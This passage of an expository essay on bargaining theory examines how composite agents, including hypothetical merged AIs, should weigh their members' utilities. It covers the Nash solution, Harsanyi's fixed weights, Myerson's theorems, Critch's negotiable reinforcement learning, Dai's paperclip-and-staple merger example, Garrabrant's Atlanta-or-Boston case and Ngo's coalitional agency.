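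The third row gives Bob no more than he would get by waiting, because it measures gains from (0, 0), as if Ann and Bob would go hungry unless they settled everything before the toss. If they could still bargain afterwards, their real disagreement point is (0.75, 0.5). The Nash solution is then the plan in the last row, and both gain from it.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives an example with the same two feasible sets. The European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over the tariff the country will charge on EU goods during accession. In one scenario the two sides care equally about the tariff, and in the other the EU cares twice as much. Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway between its limits in both. Kıbrıs treats the scenarios as separate problems. If instead neither side yet knew which one was true and both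 thought them equally likely, they would do better to agree on a high tariff if they turn out to care equally and a low one if the EU turns out to care more.

### Keeping the plan

When Nash's rule chooses the plan from (0, 0), someone always ends up with nothing. If the coin selects the cake, Bob gets all of it. Ann would lose nothing by rejecting the plan at that point, and she would get half of the cake if she could persuade Bob to bargain again.

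If Ann and Bob bargain after the toss, they will split the cake or pizza evenly. An even split is efficient in both cases, so any division that is better for one of them is worse for the other. A plan that beats waiting must therefore give one of them less in at least one case than they would get by waiting, and that person will want to reopen the agreement if that case comes up. Only parties who can bind themselves, for example with an enforceable contract, can gain from agreeing early.

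Repetition can also help. Suppose Ann and Bob toss the coin every week, and if either of them breaks the plan, they go back to bargaining after each toss. Under the plan in the last row of the table, Ann gains 0.5 by breaking it in a cake week, but then loses an average of 0.125 in every later week. She should keep it if she expects more than four further weeks. Bob gains 0.375 by breaking it in a pizza week and then loses an average of 0.0625 a week, so he should keep it if he expects more than six. But under the plan that leaves somebody with nothing, Bob averages 0.5 a week whether the plan survives or not, so he has no reason to keep it in a pizza week, however long the arrangement is expected to last. Repetition also stops working if Ann and Bob know which week will be the last, because breaking the plan in that week loses them nothing later.

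### One bargain, one set of weights

The even splits are inefficient as a plan because their supporting weights are 1:1 for the cake and 1:2 for the pizza. Any plan that maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities also maximizes the sum with the same weights within each event.

To prove it, suppose there are *m* possible events, with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ that all parties accept. A plan selects a feasible point for each event. Let *U*ᵢ be party *i*'s expected utility from the whole plan, and let *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ be the weighted sums of the parties' utilities within each event. Each expected utility is an average over events, so we can add up by party or by event and get the same total:

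*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ = *p*₁*S*₁ + … + *p*ₘ*S*ₘ.

If a plan maximizes this total, it must also maximize the weighted sum in every event with positive probability. Otherwise, the parties could switch to a feasible point with a higher weighted sum in one such event and leave the rest of the plan alone. One term on the right would rise and the others would stay the same, so the total would rise. Conversely, if every part of a plan maximizes the sum with the same weights, no other plan has a larger total.

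When the feasible set is convex in each event, the set of feasible plans is also convex, and every efficient plan has supporting weights. One bargain over plans therefore produces one set of weights for all the events it covers. (Aumann's conditional additivity depends on the same fact about adding up efficient outcomes.) Ann and Bob only need to obey the independence axiom individually and avoid plans that both could improve on. They don't need to accept the axiom as a group.

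The weights still don't always determine what Ann and Bob should do. Any ratio strictly between 1:1 and 1:2 gives Bob the cake and Ann the pizza, but the 90% plan has weights of 1:2, and at that ratio every division of the pizza gives the same weighted sum. If they wrote down only the weights, they would know to give Bob the cake, but they might give him the whole pizza too. They therefore need to remember the plan itself.

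The weights also come from one particular lottery. If the chance of a pizza is different, Nash's rule chooses a different plan, here with (0, 0) as the disagreement point:

| Chance of pizza | Cake | Pizza | Average | Supporting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (1/6, 5/6) | (2, 0) | (0.625, 0.625) | 1:1 |
| 1/2 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1:1 to 1:2 |
| 3/4 | (0, 1) | (4/3, 1/3) | (1, 0.5) | 1:2 |

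A group that makes a new bargain for each lottery therefore faces the original problem again. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the chance of pizza will be 1/4 or 3/4, and Ann and Bob wait for the result before they bargain over plans. On average they get about (0.81, 0.56), although (0.85, 0.575) was available. To avoid every such loss, they would have to bargain once, at the beginning, over everything that might happen. Harsanyi's group has a single ranking of all lotteries, which gives the same consistency without requiring anyone to foresee every bargain.

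### Myerson's two theorems

A group may want a rule that gives the same result whenever it is applied. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asks which rules do. He considers rules that pick a point from every feasible set that is convex and comprehensive, which means that the parties can always throw some utility away. A rule *f* is linear if, for any two sets *S* and *T* and any probability *p*,

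*f*(*pS* + (1 − *p*)*T*) = *p f*(*S*) + (1 − *p*)*f*(*T*).

The set *pS* + (1 − *p*)*T* contains the expected utilities of every plan when *S* comes up with probability *p* and *T* otherwise. A rule is linear if it always gives the parties the same expected utilities whether they use it before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Myerson's first theorem is that every linear and efficient rule is utilitarian, which here means that it maximizes a fixed-weight sum. Nash's rule isn't linear, because it gives expected utilities of (1, 0.5) when used before the toss and (0.75, 0.5) when used after it.

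Even with fixed weights, a rule can fail to be linear because of how it breaks ties. Suppose Ann and Bob use equal weights and choose the most equal outcome when several have the same sum. If they agree after the toss, they split the cake evenly or give Ann the pizza, for an average of (1.25, 0.25). If they agree before the toss, they choose (1, 0.5), which has the same sum and is more equal. If they broke ties by choosing the midpoint of the tied outcomes, they would get (1.25, 0.25) whether they agreed before or after the toss. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) complete Myerson's result for two people in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* by characterizing the rules that are linear and efficient.

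Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, which allows timing to matter as long as nobody loses by agreeing early. Concavity requires each party's utility on the left side of the equation above to be at least as large as on the right. A rule that is concave, efficient and choice consistent is either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives everyone equal gains on a scale that is fixed in advance. Equalizing Ann's and Bob's utilities without rescaling them gives each an average of 0.58 if they agree after the toss and 0.67 if they agree before it, so both prefer to agree early.

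Nash's rule doesn't always have this property. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Ann and Bob get separate gifts, worth 0.9 to her and 0.1 to him, and if it lands tails, they share the cake. If they bargain after the toss, they split the cake evenly when there is one, so Ann averages 0.7 and Bob 0.3. Bargaining before the toss, Nash's rule gives Bob 90% of the cake to make up for his smaller gift, and each averages 0.5. Neither plan wastes anything, but Ann would prefer to bargain after the toss.

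The egalitarian rules in Myerson's second theorem can still recommend different policies at different times. Prettenthaler (2007), in *Catastrophic risk and egalitarian principles for relief programmes*, makes this point about financial aid for the worst-off victims of floods. For example, suppose a river will flood either Ann's house or Bob's, with equal probability. The victim will have a utility of 0 and the other person 10, and a relief fund can add either 4 to the victim's utility or 6 to the other person's. After the flood, an egalitarian would give the money to the victim, for utilities of 4 and 10. Before the flood, this policy gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 7 each, whereas always giving the money to the other person would give them 8 each. An egalitarian who considers only these expected utilities should therefore choose the second policy, which leaves the victim with a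 utility of 0.

With equal weights, the person who escaped gets the money whether the group decides before or after the uncertainty is resolved, which avoids the inconsistency. But many people would say the group should help the victim both times, so consistency over time isn't enough to make a policy fair. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (2004) shows that a group that accepts several reasonable assumptions about social welfare can't judge a policy purely by people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, and must also consider how things turn out.

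### A test for scale-invariant rules

Both kinds of rule in Myerson's theorems need a fixed scale for comparing utilities, which scale invariance rules out. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, adapts Myerson's approach to bargaining without such a scale. The paper keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance from Nash's theorem, and replaces choice consistency with the weak linearity axiom. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Unlike Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it is also efficient ex ante when the bargaining problem is a lottery over future problems.

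Peitler interprets the new axiom as a condition of dynamic consistency. An arbitrator who doesn't yet know what the feasible set will be plans an outcome for each possible set. The axiom requires the expected utilities from this plan to be the solution to the expected problem.

For the cake and the pizza, relative utilitarianism can meet this condition. Before the toss, Ann's largest expected gain is 1.5 and Bob's is 1, so the rule selects (1, 0.5), which gives Bob the cake if the toss yields cake and Ann the pizza if it yields pizza. After the toss, the rule allows every division of either, including the planned one, but also the even splits, which are inefficient as a plan. Ann and Bob are sure to avoid this inefficiency only if they remember their plan and use it to break ties.

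Ties can't help when the frontiers are curved. Suppose one feasible set is a quarter circle with radius 1, and the other is the same set with Ann's utilities doubled. Efficiency and symmetry require (0.71, 0.71) in the first set, and scale invariance then requires (1.41, 0.71) in the second. If a fair coin picks the set, the average is (1.06, 0.71). A plan with weights of 2:3 in both sets averages (1.08, 0.72), which is better for both Ann and Bob. No rule that keeps these three axioms can be linear for every pair of problems, so the word "weak" in Baris's axiom is essential. Relative utilitarianism uses the same weights after the toss as before it if the parties' largest gains are in the same proportion in every event. If they aren't, Ann and Bob should apply the rule to the lottery as a whole and commit to the result.

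The quarter circles also show that waiting can do little harm. Ann and Bob could each get about 1.4% more by agreeing on a plan in advance, compared with 14% more in the example with the cake and the pizza. When the frontier is curved, each further concession takes more from the person who makes it and helps the other person less, so there is less to gain from giving one of them nearly everything.

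### Settling early without losing

Perles and Maschler (1981) observe in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* that points in a feasible set often represent expectations about uncertain events. The feasible set then changes as the parties learn more, and one of them may want to delay. The paper develops a rule for two parties under which both always prefer an immediate agreement to waiting for a new feasible set.

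The Maschler-Perles rule is superadditive, which means that combining two problems gives each party at least the sum of what the two separate solutions give them. For a scale-invariant rule, this is the same as Myerson's concavity condition, because multiplying everybody's utilities by a probability multiplies the solution by that probability. *The Maschler-Perles solution* (Rosenmüller, 2011) describes the rule as the only superadditive solution with the usual covariance properties, such as scale invariance.

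The solution is the point halfway along the frontier, using an unusual measure of length. If Ann's utility rises by *a* and Bob's falls by *b* along a straight stretch, the length of that stretch is √(*ab*). If Ann restates her utilities in units half as large, every length is multiplied by √2, so the halfway point stays at the same outcome.

The cake and the pizza each have a single straight stretch, so the rule splits both evenly. For the lottery over them, the stretch from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5) has length 0.71 and the stretch from there to (1.5, 0) has length 0.5, so the halfway point is about (0.85, 0.57). Ann and Bob both prefer this to waiting, which would give them (0.75, 0.5). In the example with the separate gifts, the rule gives (0.7, 0.3) both before and after the toss, so Ann no longer has a reason to delay.

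The Perles-Maschler solution ensures that neither party wants to wait, but they still end up with the inefficient even splits if they bargain after the toss. It also has to give up choice consistency, since by Nash's theorem only Nash's rule could keep it, and under that rule a party sometimes gains by waiting. If Bob can eat at most half of the cake, for instance, the frontier runs from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), and the solution moves to (3/4, 1/4) even though the even split is still available.

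The guarantee doesn't hold with more people. Perles (1982), in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games*, proves that the axioms are incompatible even for three-person games in which every agreement must be unanimous. Calvo Ramón and Gutierrez (1994), in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games*, generalize the solution by having the parties move through a series of intermediate agreements, with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution determining each move. Because of Perles's result, this method can't preserve all the original axioms. A group of three or more that wants a scale-invariant rule may therefore have to accept that somebody will sometimes gain by stalling.

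### When the parties disagree about the odds

So far, Ann and Bob have agreed that the coin is fair. If they disagree about the probabilities, an efficient plan can require their weights to change. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two players who build a machine to act for them, such as two countries sharing a powerful AI system or a couple buying a household robot. The players have different utilities and different beliefs about what the machine will observe, and they choose its policy before it observes anything.

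We can adapt the earlier proof by giving each party its own probability for each event. Let *q*₁ be the probability that Ann gives to some event and *q*₂ the probability that Bob gives to it. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities in that event, it contributes

*w*₁*q*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂*u*₂

to the weighted sum of their expected utilities. Within the event, Ann's weight is therefore *w*₁*q*₁ and Bob's is *w*₂*q*₂. If they start with equal weights, and Ann gave a probability of 0.8 to what happened while Bob gave it 0.2, the weights become 4:1.

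Critch proves this for machines that make a series of observations and decisions. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights for which the machine chooses every action in the following way. It multiplies each player's starting weight by the probability that player gave to all the observations so far, taking the machine's past actions as given. It then maximizes the weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, using each player's own beliefs to calculate that player's expected utility. If the players have the same beliefs, both weights are always multiplied by the same number, so the policy maximizes a fixed-weight sum.

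In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake. For each player, a whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Ann is 90% confident that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% confident that it will look green. They could tell the robot to split the cake, for 20 each. But if the robot gives Ann the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, and Critch shows that whatever fixed weights it uses, at least one player expects less than 27. With equal weights at the start, shifting them has the following effect:

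| Each player's confidence in their own colour | Weights after red | What the robot does after red | Utility each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3:2 | Splits the cake | 20 |
| 80% | 4:1 | Gives it all to Ann | 24 |
| 90% | 9:1 | Gives it all to Ann | 27 |

An even split maximizes the weighted sum as long as neither player's weight is more than twice the other's. The bet is therefore worthwhile only if both players are more than two-thirds confident.

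One might doubt that a group should want this bet. The players' utilities add up to 30 whichever colour the robot sees, when they could have added up to 40. Both players expect to gain only because their beliefs conflict, and no single probability of red would make the bet better than an even split for both of them. Mongin and Pivato distinguish an ex ante Pareto principle, which requires following unanimous preferences held before the uncertainty is resolved, from an ex post principle, which requires following those held afterwards. Critch uses the ex ante version, which is reasonable for his purpose because players who find such a bet attractive may refuse to build a shared machine without it. The ex ante principle is less convincing as an account of what would be good for the players.

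The shift in weights can also become very large. Suppose Ann thinks that each day has a 60% chance of sun, Bob thinks the chance is 50%, and 60% of days turn out to be sunny. Each sunny day multiplies the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's by 1.2, and each other day multiplies it by 0.8. After a year, Ann's weight is about 1,550 times Bob's, so Bob has almost no influence, even over decisions unrelated to the weather. He can limit this loss by being less certain. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann's forecasts are right, he always gives the observations at least a tenth of the probability that she does, so the ratio of their weights can grow to at most ten times its starting value.

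Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ann knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should take his opinion as evidence and change her own. Critch suggests she might give up some weight in exchange for what he knows. People might also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement, and the theorem doesn't prevent this.

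The theorem also doesn't determine which starting weights to use. A policy that ignores Bob completely is Pareto optimal, and Critch leaves the task of ruling out such policies to further work on bargaining. Where the frontier is flat, the weights may also permit outcomes that are worse for one player than no agreement. Critch proposes adjusting the players' utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves and the weights select a single point.

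Critch's proof suggests another way to think about the changing weights. In this story, an invisible coin decides at the start whether Ann's beliefs about the world and her utility function are both correct, or Bob's are. The starting weights are the probabilities of the two outcomes. A machine that believed the story would update those probabilities as it made observations, and the results would be exactly the weights in the theorem. Critch thinks that a person who balances several outlooks in this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question. But the coin is fictional, and a person's accurate predictions, about the weather for example, aren't evidence that their values are better.

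### Evidence and options

The weights can change from one event to another because the parties disagreed about the probabilities or because they bargained separately over different options. The cake and the pizza separate the second cause from the first, and Critch's robot does the reverse:

| | Cake or pizza | Red or green cake |
|---|---|---|
| Do the feasible sets differ? | Yes | No |
| Do the parties' probabilities differ? | No | Yes |
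| Weights in an efficient plan | The same in both events | 9:1 after red, 1:9 after green |
| Weights if the parties wait and use Nash's rule | 1:1 for the cake, 1:2 for the pizza | The same in both events |

The table assumes equal starting weights for the efficient plan with the robot. In that example, the players lose if their weights stay the same. Both expected 27 from the bet, but bargaining after the observation gives them only 20 each, because the options don't depend on the colour. In the example with the cake and the pizza, both players lose if their weights change, because they agreed on the probabilities and so had nothing to bet on.

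An observer who sees only the changing weights can't tell which kind of change it is. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1/2 chance of pizza, Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance, and their weights start at 2:3. If there is a cake, we multiply Ann's weight by 1/2 and Bob's by 1/3, which gives 1:1. If there is a pizza, we multiply by 1/2 and 2/3, which gives 1:2. These weights support the two even splits, so with these beliefs Ann and Bob can split everything evenly and waste nothing. Bob now thinks a pizza is more likely than Ann does, so he wouldn't give up 40% of it for half a cake.

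## Should a composite agent bargain or use fixed weights?

Anyone who builds a composite agent has to decide whether its weights may change when its options do. Harsanyi's theorem seems to settle this, because it shows that any agent that obeys the expected-utility axioms and respects unanimity must use fixed weights. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that acts for all of humanity by doing what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post recommends rescaling everyone's utilities and adding them up, and warns that under any other rule the AI could choose something bad for everybody.

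The warning assumes that the AI obeys the expected-utility axioms. Nash's rule breaks one of them and is still efficient within each feasible set, but it can be inefficient when the agent faces several sets. In the earlier example, separate bargains over the cake and the pizza left both Ann and Bob with less than they could have had.

This suggests a better argument for fixed weights, which doesn't assume that a group must obey the axioms. Suppose two agents are about to merge and want a plan that they can't both improve on. If they agree on the probabilities, such a plan maximizes the same weighted sum of their utilities in every event, so they can carry it out by building an agent with those weights and telling it how to break ties. The argument's only assumption about what the agents want is that each wants more utility for itself. But it also assumes that they can agree on a plan for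 everything that might happen, and that they can build something that will stick to it.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between AIs with cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows something the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third whose utility function is a weighted sum of theirs and give it everything they own.

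Within two months, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a case in which this plan fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants 60% to become staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a destructive war or taking half of the universe each.

Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of reaching 60% staples and an 88% chance of reaching 60% paperclips, and that each AI would have a 30% chance of success if they fought.

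| What the AIs do | Paperclip AI's chance of success | Staple AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 30% | 30% |
| Merge with equal weights | 0% | 90% |
| Toss a fair coin and pursue the winner's goal | 44% | 45% |

With equal weights, the merged AI would make only staples, because that plan is slightly more likely to succeed, so the paperclip AI refuses to merge. Giving paperclips 3% more weight would reverse the result, and then the staple AI would refuse. Both would accept a coin toss between the two plans, but an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to obey standard decision theory, which was developed for individuals rather than groups.

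One reply to Dai's example is that the AIs can first toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. That AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Before the toss, the pair preferred a lottery to both of its results, but the pair no longer exists once the new AI replaces it. Dai's example gives us good reason to expect that AIs won't merge on just any fixed weights, but weaker reason to expect the merged AI to violate the axioms.

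The coin can be biased. If the paperclip AI had a 50% chance of winning a war and the staple AI a 10% chance, the paperclip AI would insist on a coin that favoured it at least 57% of the time. The staple AI would accept anything up to 89%. Nash's rule, with war as the disagreement point, gives the midpoint of this range, 73%.

Fixed weights also do better if the AIs merge before they know which goal is easier. Suppose they know that one goal will have a 90% chance of success and the other 60%, but either goal is equally likely to be the easier one. A merged AI with equal weights will wait to learn which goal is easier and then pursue it, which gives each founder a 45% chance of success. If the founders instead toss a coin now and commit to the winner's goal, each has only a 37.5% chance.

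In Dai's other example, which is about beliefs, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs $1, the contents are worth 3 to either AI, and the best other use of the dollar is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but each has a different one in mind. If they stay separate, each tries its own and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 from an attempt, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone. The two AIs therefore refuse to merge.

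Critch's rule avoids this problem by evaluating each founder's prospects using that founder's own beliefs, so a machine that followed it would try both combinations. But trying both costs 4 and wins at most 3, because at most one combination can be right. The cautious merged AI therefore makes a better decision than its founders would.

### Splitting $100

The AIs' prize was indivisible, but the same difficulty can arise with money. Suppose an agent has $100 to divide between Ann and Bob, and each of them values every dollar equally. As with the cake, maximizing a fixed-weight sum either gives one of them everything or leaves all divisions tied. A weighted Nash solution with exponents of 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob gives Ann $60 and Bob $40.

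Garrabrant calls this general approach geometric rationality, after the geometric mean. Some of its supporters think Harsanyi's theorem is an impossibility result. They argue that Ann and Bob would never both accept any fixed weights, so an agent that obeys the axioms can't represent a voluntary agreement between them.

That goes too far, because Ann and Bob could both accept equal weights with an instruction to divide the money evenly if there is a tie. This doesn't violate any axiom, but it is fragile. If sending any money to Ann costs a cent and sending it to Bob is free, there is no longer a tie, and Bob gets all $100. Under Nash's rule with equal exponents, each would still get just under $50.

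*Total utilitarianism is fine* calls the $100 argument "quite silly" because it applies our intuitions about real money to people who are nothing like us. For most people, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If Ann's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of what they receive, equal weights give each of them $50, and weights of 2:1 in Ann's favor give her $80. If they also care about fairness, their utility functions should already reflect that.

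This is a good answer for sums of money large enough to change what a dollar is worth, but it doesn't help with Dai's AIs. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is always linear in probability, so when two parties want the same indivisible thing, their frontier is a straight line, however quickly the marginal value of money declines.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* also argues that a group should combine its members' attitudes to risk without adding an aversion of its own, and this argument does apply to lotteries. The post derives this claim from the condition that a group is indifferent whenever all its members are. But Nash's product meets that condition too. If Ann and Bob don't mind gambling, it ranks $50 each equally with a coin toss for the whole $100, as they do. Nash's rule makes the group averse to plans that give one of them poor prospects, not to their gambles, and the condition alone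 doesn't rule out that aversion.

The same choice can arise within one person. Suppose somebody's wish to help others has an exponent of 0.1, their other wishes have a total exponent of 0.9, and both sides value money linearly. Under Nash's rule, the person gives 10% of their income to charity. If charities become ten times as effective, the share is still 10%, because the rule is scale invariant. With fixed weights, the person gives everything or nothing, and the same improvement could move them from nothing to everything.

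People will pay only a little more to save many birds from oil ponds than to save a few, as if concern for birds had a fixed share of the budget. Supporters of the geometric approach point to this behaviour, but it is weak evidence for bargaining because these people may have trouble imagining large numbers of birds. If so, they might want to correct their behaviour.

### Paying for a larger total

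*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* recommends finding out whether the parties can pay each other before deciding how to divide anything. Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide 100 tokens. Ann can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each token for $10 million.

| Arrangement | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the tokens by Nash's rule | $0.50 | $500 million |
| Bob takes all the tokens and pays Ann half the money | $500 million | $500 million |
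| Bob takes all the tokens, and they share only the gain over dividing them | about $250 million | about $750 million |

The post recommends the arrangement in the second row. It argues that Bob's way of exchanging tokens is the only one worth using, and that neither person can get the billion dollars without the other's agreement. If Bob had paid to acquire his ability, he should get his costs back first.

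Some readers objected that this ignores how little the tokens are worth to Ann, who could get no more than $1 for all of them. Bob also has no reason to agree to payments, since he gets $500 million with or without them. If he and Ann would otherwise divide the tokens evenly, that division is their real disagreement point, and Nash's rule leads to the arrangement in the third row.

Payments strengthen the case for fixed weights. If Ann and Bob both value money linearly and have enough of it, the agent can count a dollar to either of them the same in every decision. It then makes the total as large as possible, leaving only the split to bargain over. The $100 was a hard case because the total was already fixed.

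Parts of a single mind don't have money to pay each other. Diffractor's CoCo equilibrium uses an imaginary currency, but its members never make the payments. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that they could trade weight instead, as the players in Critch's model do when they bet on what the machine will observe. One part could give way on one decision in return for more weight in a later one. But if both decisions are foreseeable and the parts agree on the probabilities, they can do at least as well by planning them together, using the same weights for both. Trading weight makes more sense when the parts disagree about what will happen or couldn't have planned for it.

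### Atlanta or Boston

Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom because of a case with no money and no indivisible prize. A married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much better than either city. For Alice, California is about as good as Boston. Garrabrant doesn't assign utilities, but these fit his description:

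| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.430 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.376 |

If they have to choose between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston. But if they are planning what to do in case the California offer doesn't come, they choose Atlanta. Bob already has an 80% chance of getting what he most wants, so it seems fair to give Alice her preference otherwise. The independence axiom forbids this reversal, because both plans contain the same 80% chance of California. With these utilities, any chance of California above about 3% is enough to cause the reversal.

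At the chosen plan, Alice's weight is 1/0.5 = 2 and Bob's is 1/0.86, or about 1.16. If the offer doesn't come, Atlanta scores 2.15 with these weights and Boston scores 1.61, so an agent that kept the weights from the original plan would also choose Atlanta. Once the couple have made their plan, they behave like a fixed-weight agent. The conflict with independence appears only when we compare their plan with what they would have done if California had never been possible. Choosing Boston requires Alice's weight to be at most 0.8 times Bob's, and in the plan it is about 1.7 times his.

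These weights support the plan only if the couple will definitely go to California when they can, as Garrabrant assumes. Otherwise, the same weights would favour Atlanta even over California. If the couple could also decide by lottery whether to accept the offer, they would turn it down one time in seven under Nash's rule. This raises the product from 0.430 to 0.435, and Atlanta is still the fallback.

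### The money pump

The usual argument against such preferences is that somebody could make money from them. Suppose the couple's plan has Boston as the fallback. They pay a penny to change it to Atlanta, because Atlanta scores 0.430 and Boston 0.376. If the offer then doesn't come, only Atlanta and Boston remain. Boston now scores 0.28 and Atlanta 0.27, so they pay another penny to change back, and are left with their original plan and two pennies less.

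*On The Independence Axiom* traces the best version of this argument to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. An agent has to satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and makes each choice by considering only what is still possible. But carrying out its plans is enough for an agent to escape the money pump. The couple can refuse the second trade, even though they would choose Boston if they were starting afresh.

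Garrabrant gives this answer. He describes the couple as updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned how things turned out. They still take into account the worlds in which Bob gets his job, even though they aren't in one. Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, which he called resolute choice, in a 1990 book.

*On The Independence Axiom* also describes "sophisticated" choosers, who predict their later choices and plan around them. A sophisticated couple would foresee that they would end up in Boston if no offer came, so they would never pay to make Atlanta the fallback. Nobody could exploit them, but they would get only the plan worth 0.376. To get the plan worth 0.430, Bob has to accept Atlanta when the offer doesn't come, although reopening the question could raise his utility from 0.3 to 0.7.

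It is reasonable to hold Bob to an agreement he made, but Garrabrant also applies the idea to agreements the couple never made. Suppose Bob gets the offer, they decide to move, and the employer's money disappears overnight. They had never discussed Atlanta or Boston, but they could still ask what they would have agreed to if they had.

The answer may depend on when Alice and Bob imagine themselves agreeing. If the chance of the job was 80% last week, they would have chosen Atlanta as the fallback. If it was only 1% a year ago, they would have chosen Boston, with a product of 0.281 against 0.275. Unlike an actual agreement, a hypothetical one has no date, and Alice and Bob will each prefer a different one.

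### Can the couple keep independence?

One proposal is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after a failed job offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" could be different outcomes with different utilities for the couple. The couple could then choose Boston in one case and Atlanta in the other without violating independence.

Relabelling the outcomes to include their history works if Alice or Bob cares about that history. For example, Alice might be upset if Bob broke his promise, which would make Boston worse for her. But suppose neither's utility for Atlanta or Boston depends on what happened with the job. Harsanyi's unanimity premise then requires the couple to be indifferent to the history too, so relabelling would save independence only by violating unanimity.

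Insurance is another possibility. If the offer doesn't come, Bob gains 0.4 from living in Boston instead of Atlanta, and Alice loses 0.5. Both would prefer Boston if Bob could give Alice something worth more than 0.5 to her while giving up less than 0.4 himself. They could write this into their plan before they hear about the job. Garrabrant agrees that if Alice and Bob could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum at that rate. But he deliberately chose a decision so large that compensation might be impossible. This assumption is realistic, since few couples could put a price on where to spend the rest of their lives, but it limits what we can learn from the example about companies or governments.

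Other critics deny that the couple has preferences. In their view, Nash's rule is a mechanism, meaning a procedure for reaching a decision. A mechanism may be inefficient or inconsistent for good reasons, such as making it harder to lie, but they think we shouldn't treat it as a form of rationality or as evidence against the axioms. Garrabrant responds by asking whether these critics think Bob has preferences. Bob may also consist of parts that want different things, and it isn't obvious why he should count as an agent if the couple doesn't.

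Whether we call a composite AI's decision rule a preference or a mechanism doesn't settle what the AI should do. If the rule lets other people take the AI's money, its members lose that money whatever we call the rule, but they avoid the loss if the AI can keep to a plan they chose.

### Agents built as coalitions

In 2025, Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had recently left OpenAI, generalized from cases like these. He wants a theory of agency that applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. His proposal, coalitional agency, which he describes as a rough sketch, treats each agent as a group of subagents that both cooperate and compete.

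Ngo begins with the same problem as the $100 argument, using two agents who value cake linearly. He adds that a merged agent indifferent between all divisions could change its mind for the tiniest incentive. In his first version, Ngo acknowledged that the agents could toss a coin to decide whose utility the new agent would maximize, but objected that this would give one of them priority indefinitely.

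One critic replied that agents with truly linear utilities wouldn't mind the risk of getting nothing. Suppose two agents share a budget of 100. A cake for one will cost 1 and a cake for the other will cost 1.25, and each agent is equally likely to be the one with the cheaper cakes. If they always get equal numbers of cakes, each gets about 44. If the whole budget goes to the agent with the cheaper cakes, each can expect 50 on average, so both should prefer this arrangement even though one of them will get nothing.

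Ngo accepted the point about ideal agents and revised his argument. He now objects to the coin because agents who prefer the toss to either result aren't acting together as an expected-utility maximizer, and because whoever loses has a strong incentive to break the agreement. He also changed his account of why Garrabrant rejects independence. The reason he first gave was that rational agents should be able to follow through on commitments about how they will decide. In the revision, the reason is that they should be able to "lock in values like fairness", based on agreements that may be hypothetical.

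Ngo's second objection is stronger than the first. Dai's AIs can meet the first by tossing the coin before they build anything, but they still need the loser to hand over its resources, which it may not want to do. Similarly, if agents give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to please, they have a reason to misstate their costs, and the one who will get nothing has a reason to leave. A member's ally could also offer the group cheap cake on the condition that the member eats it.

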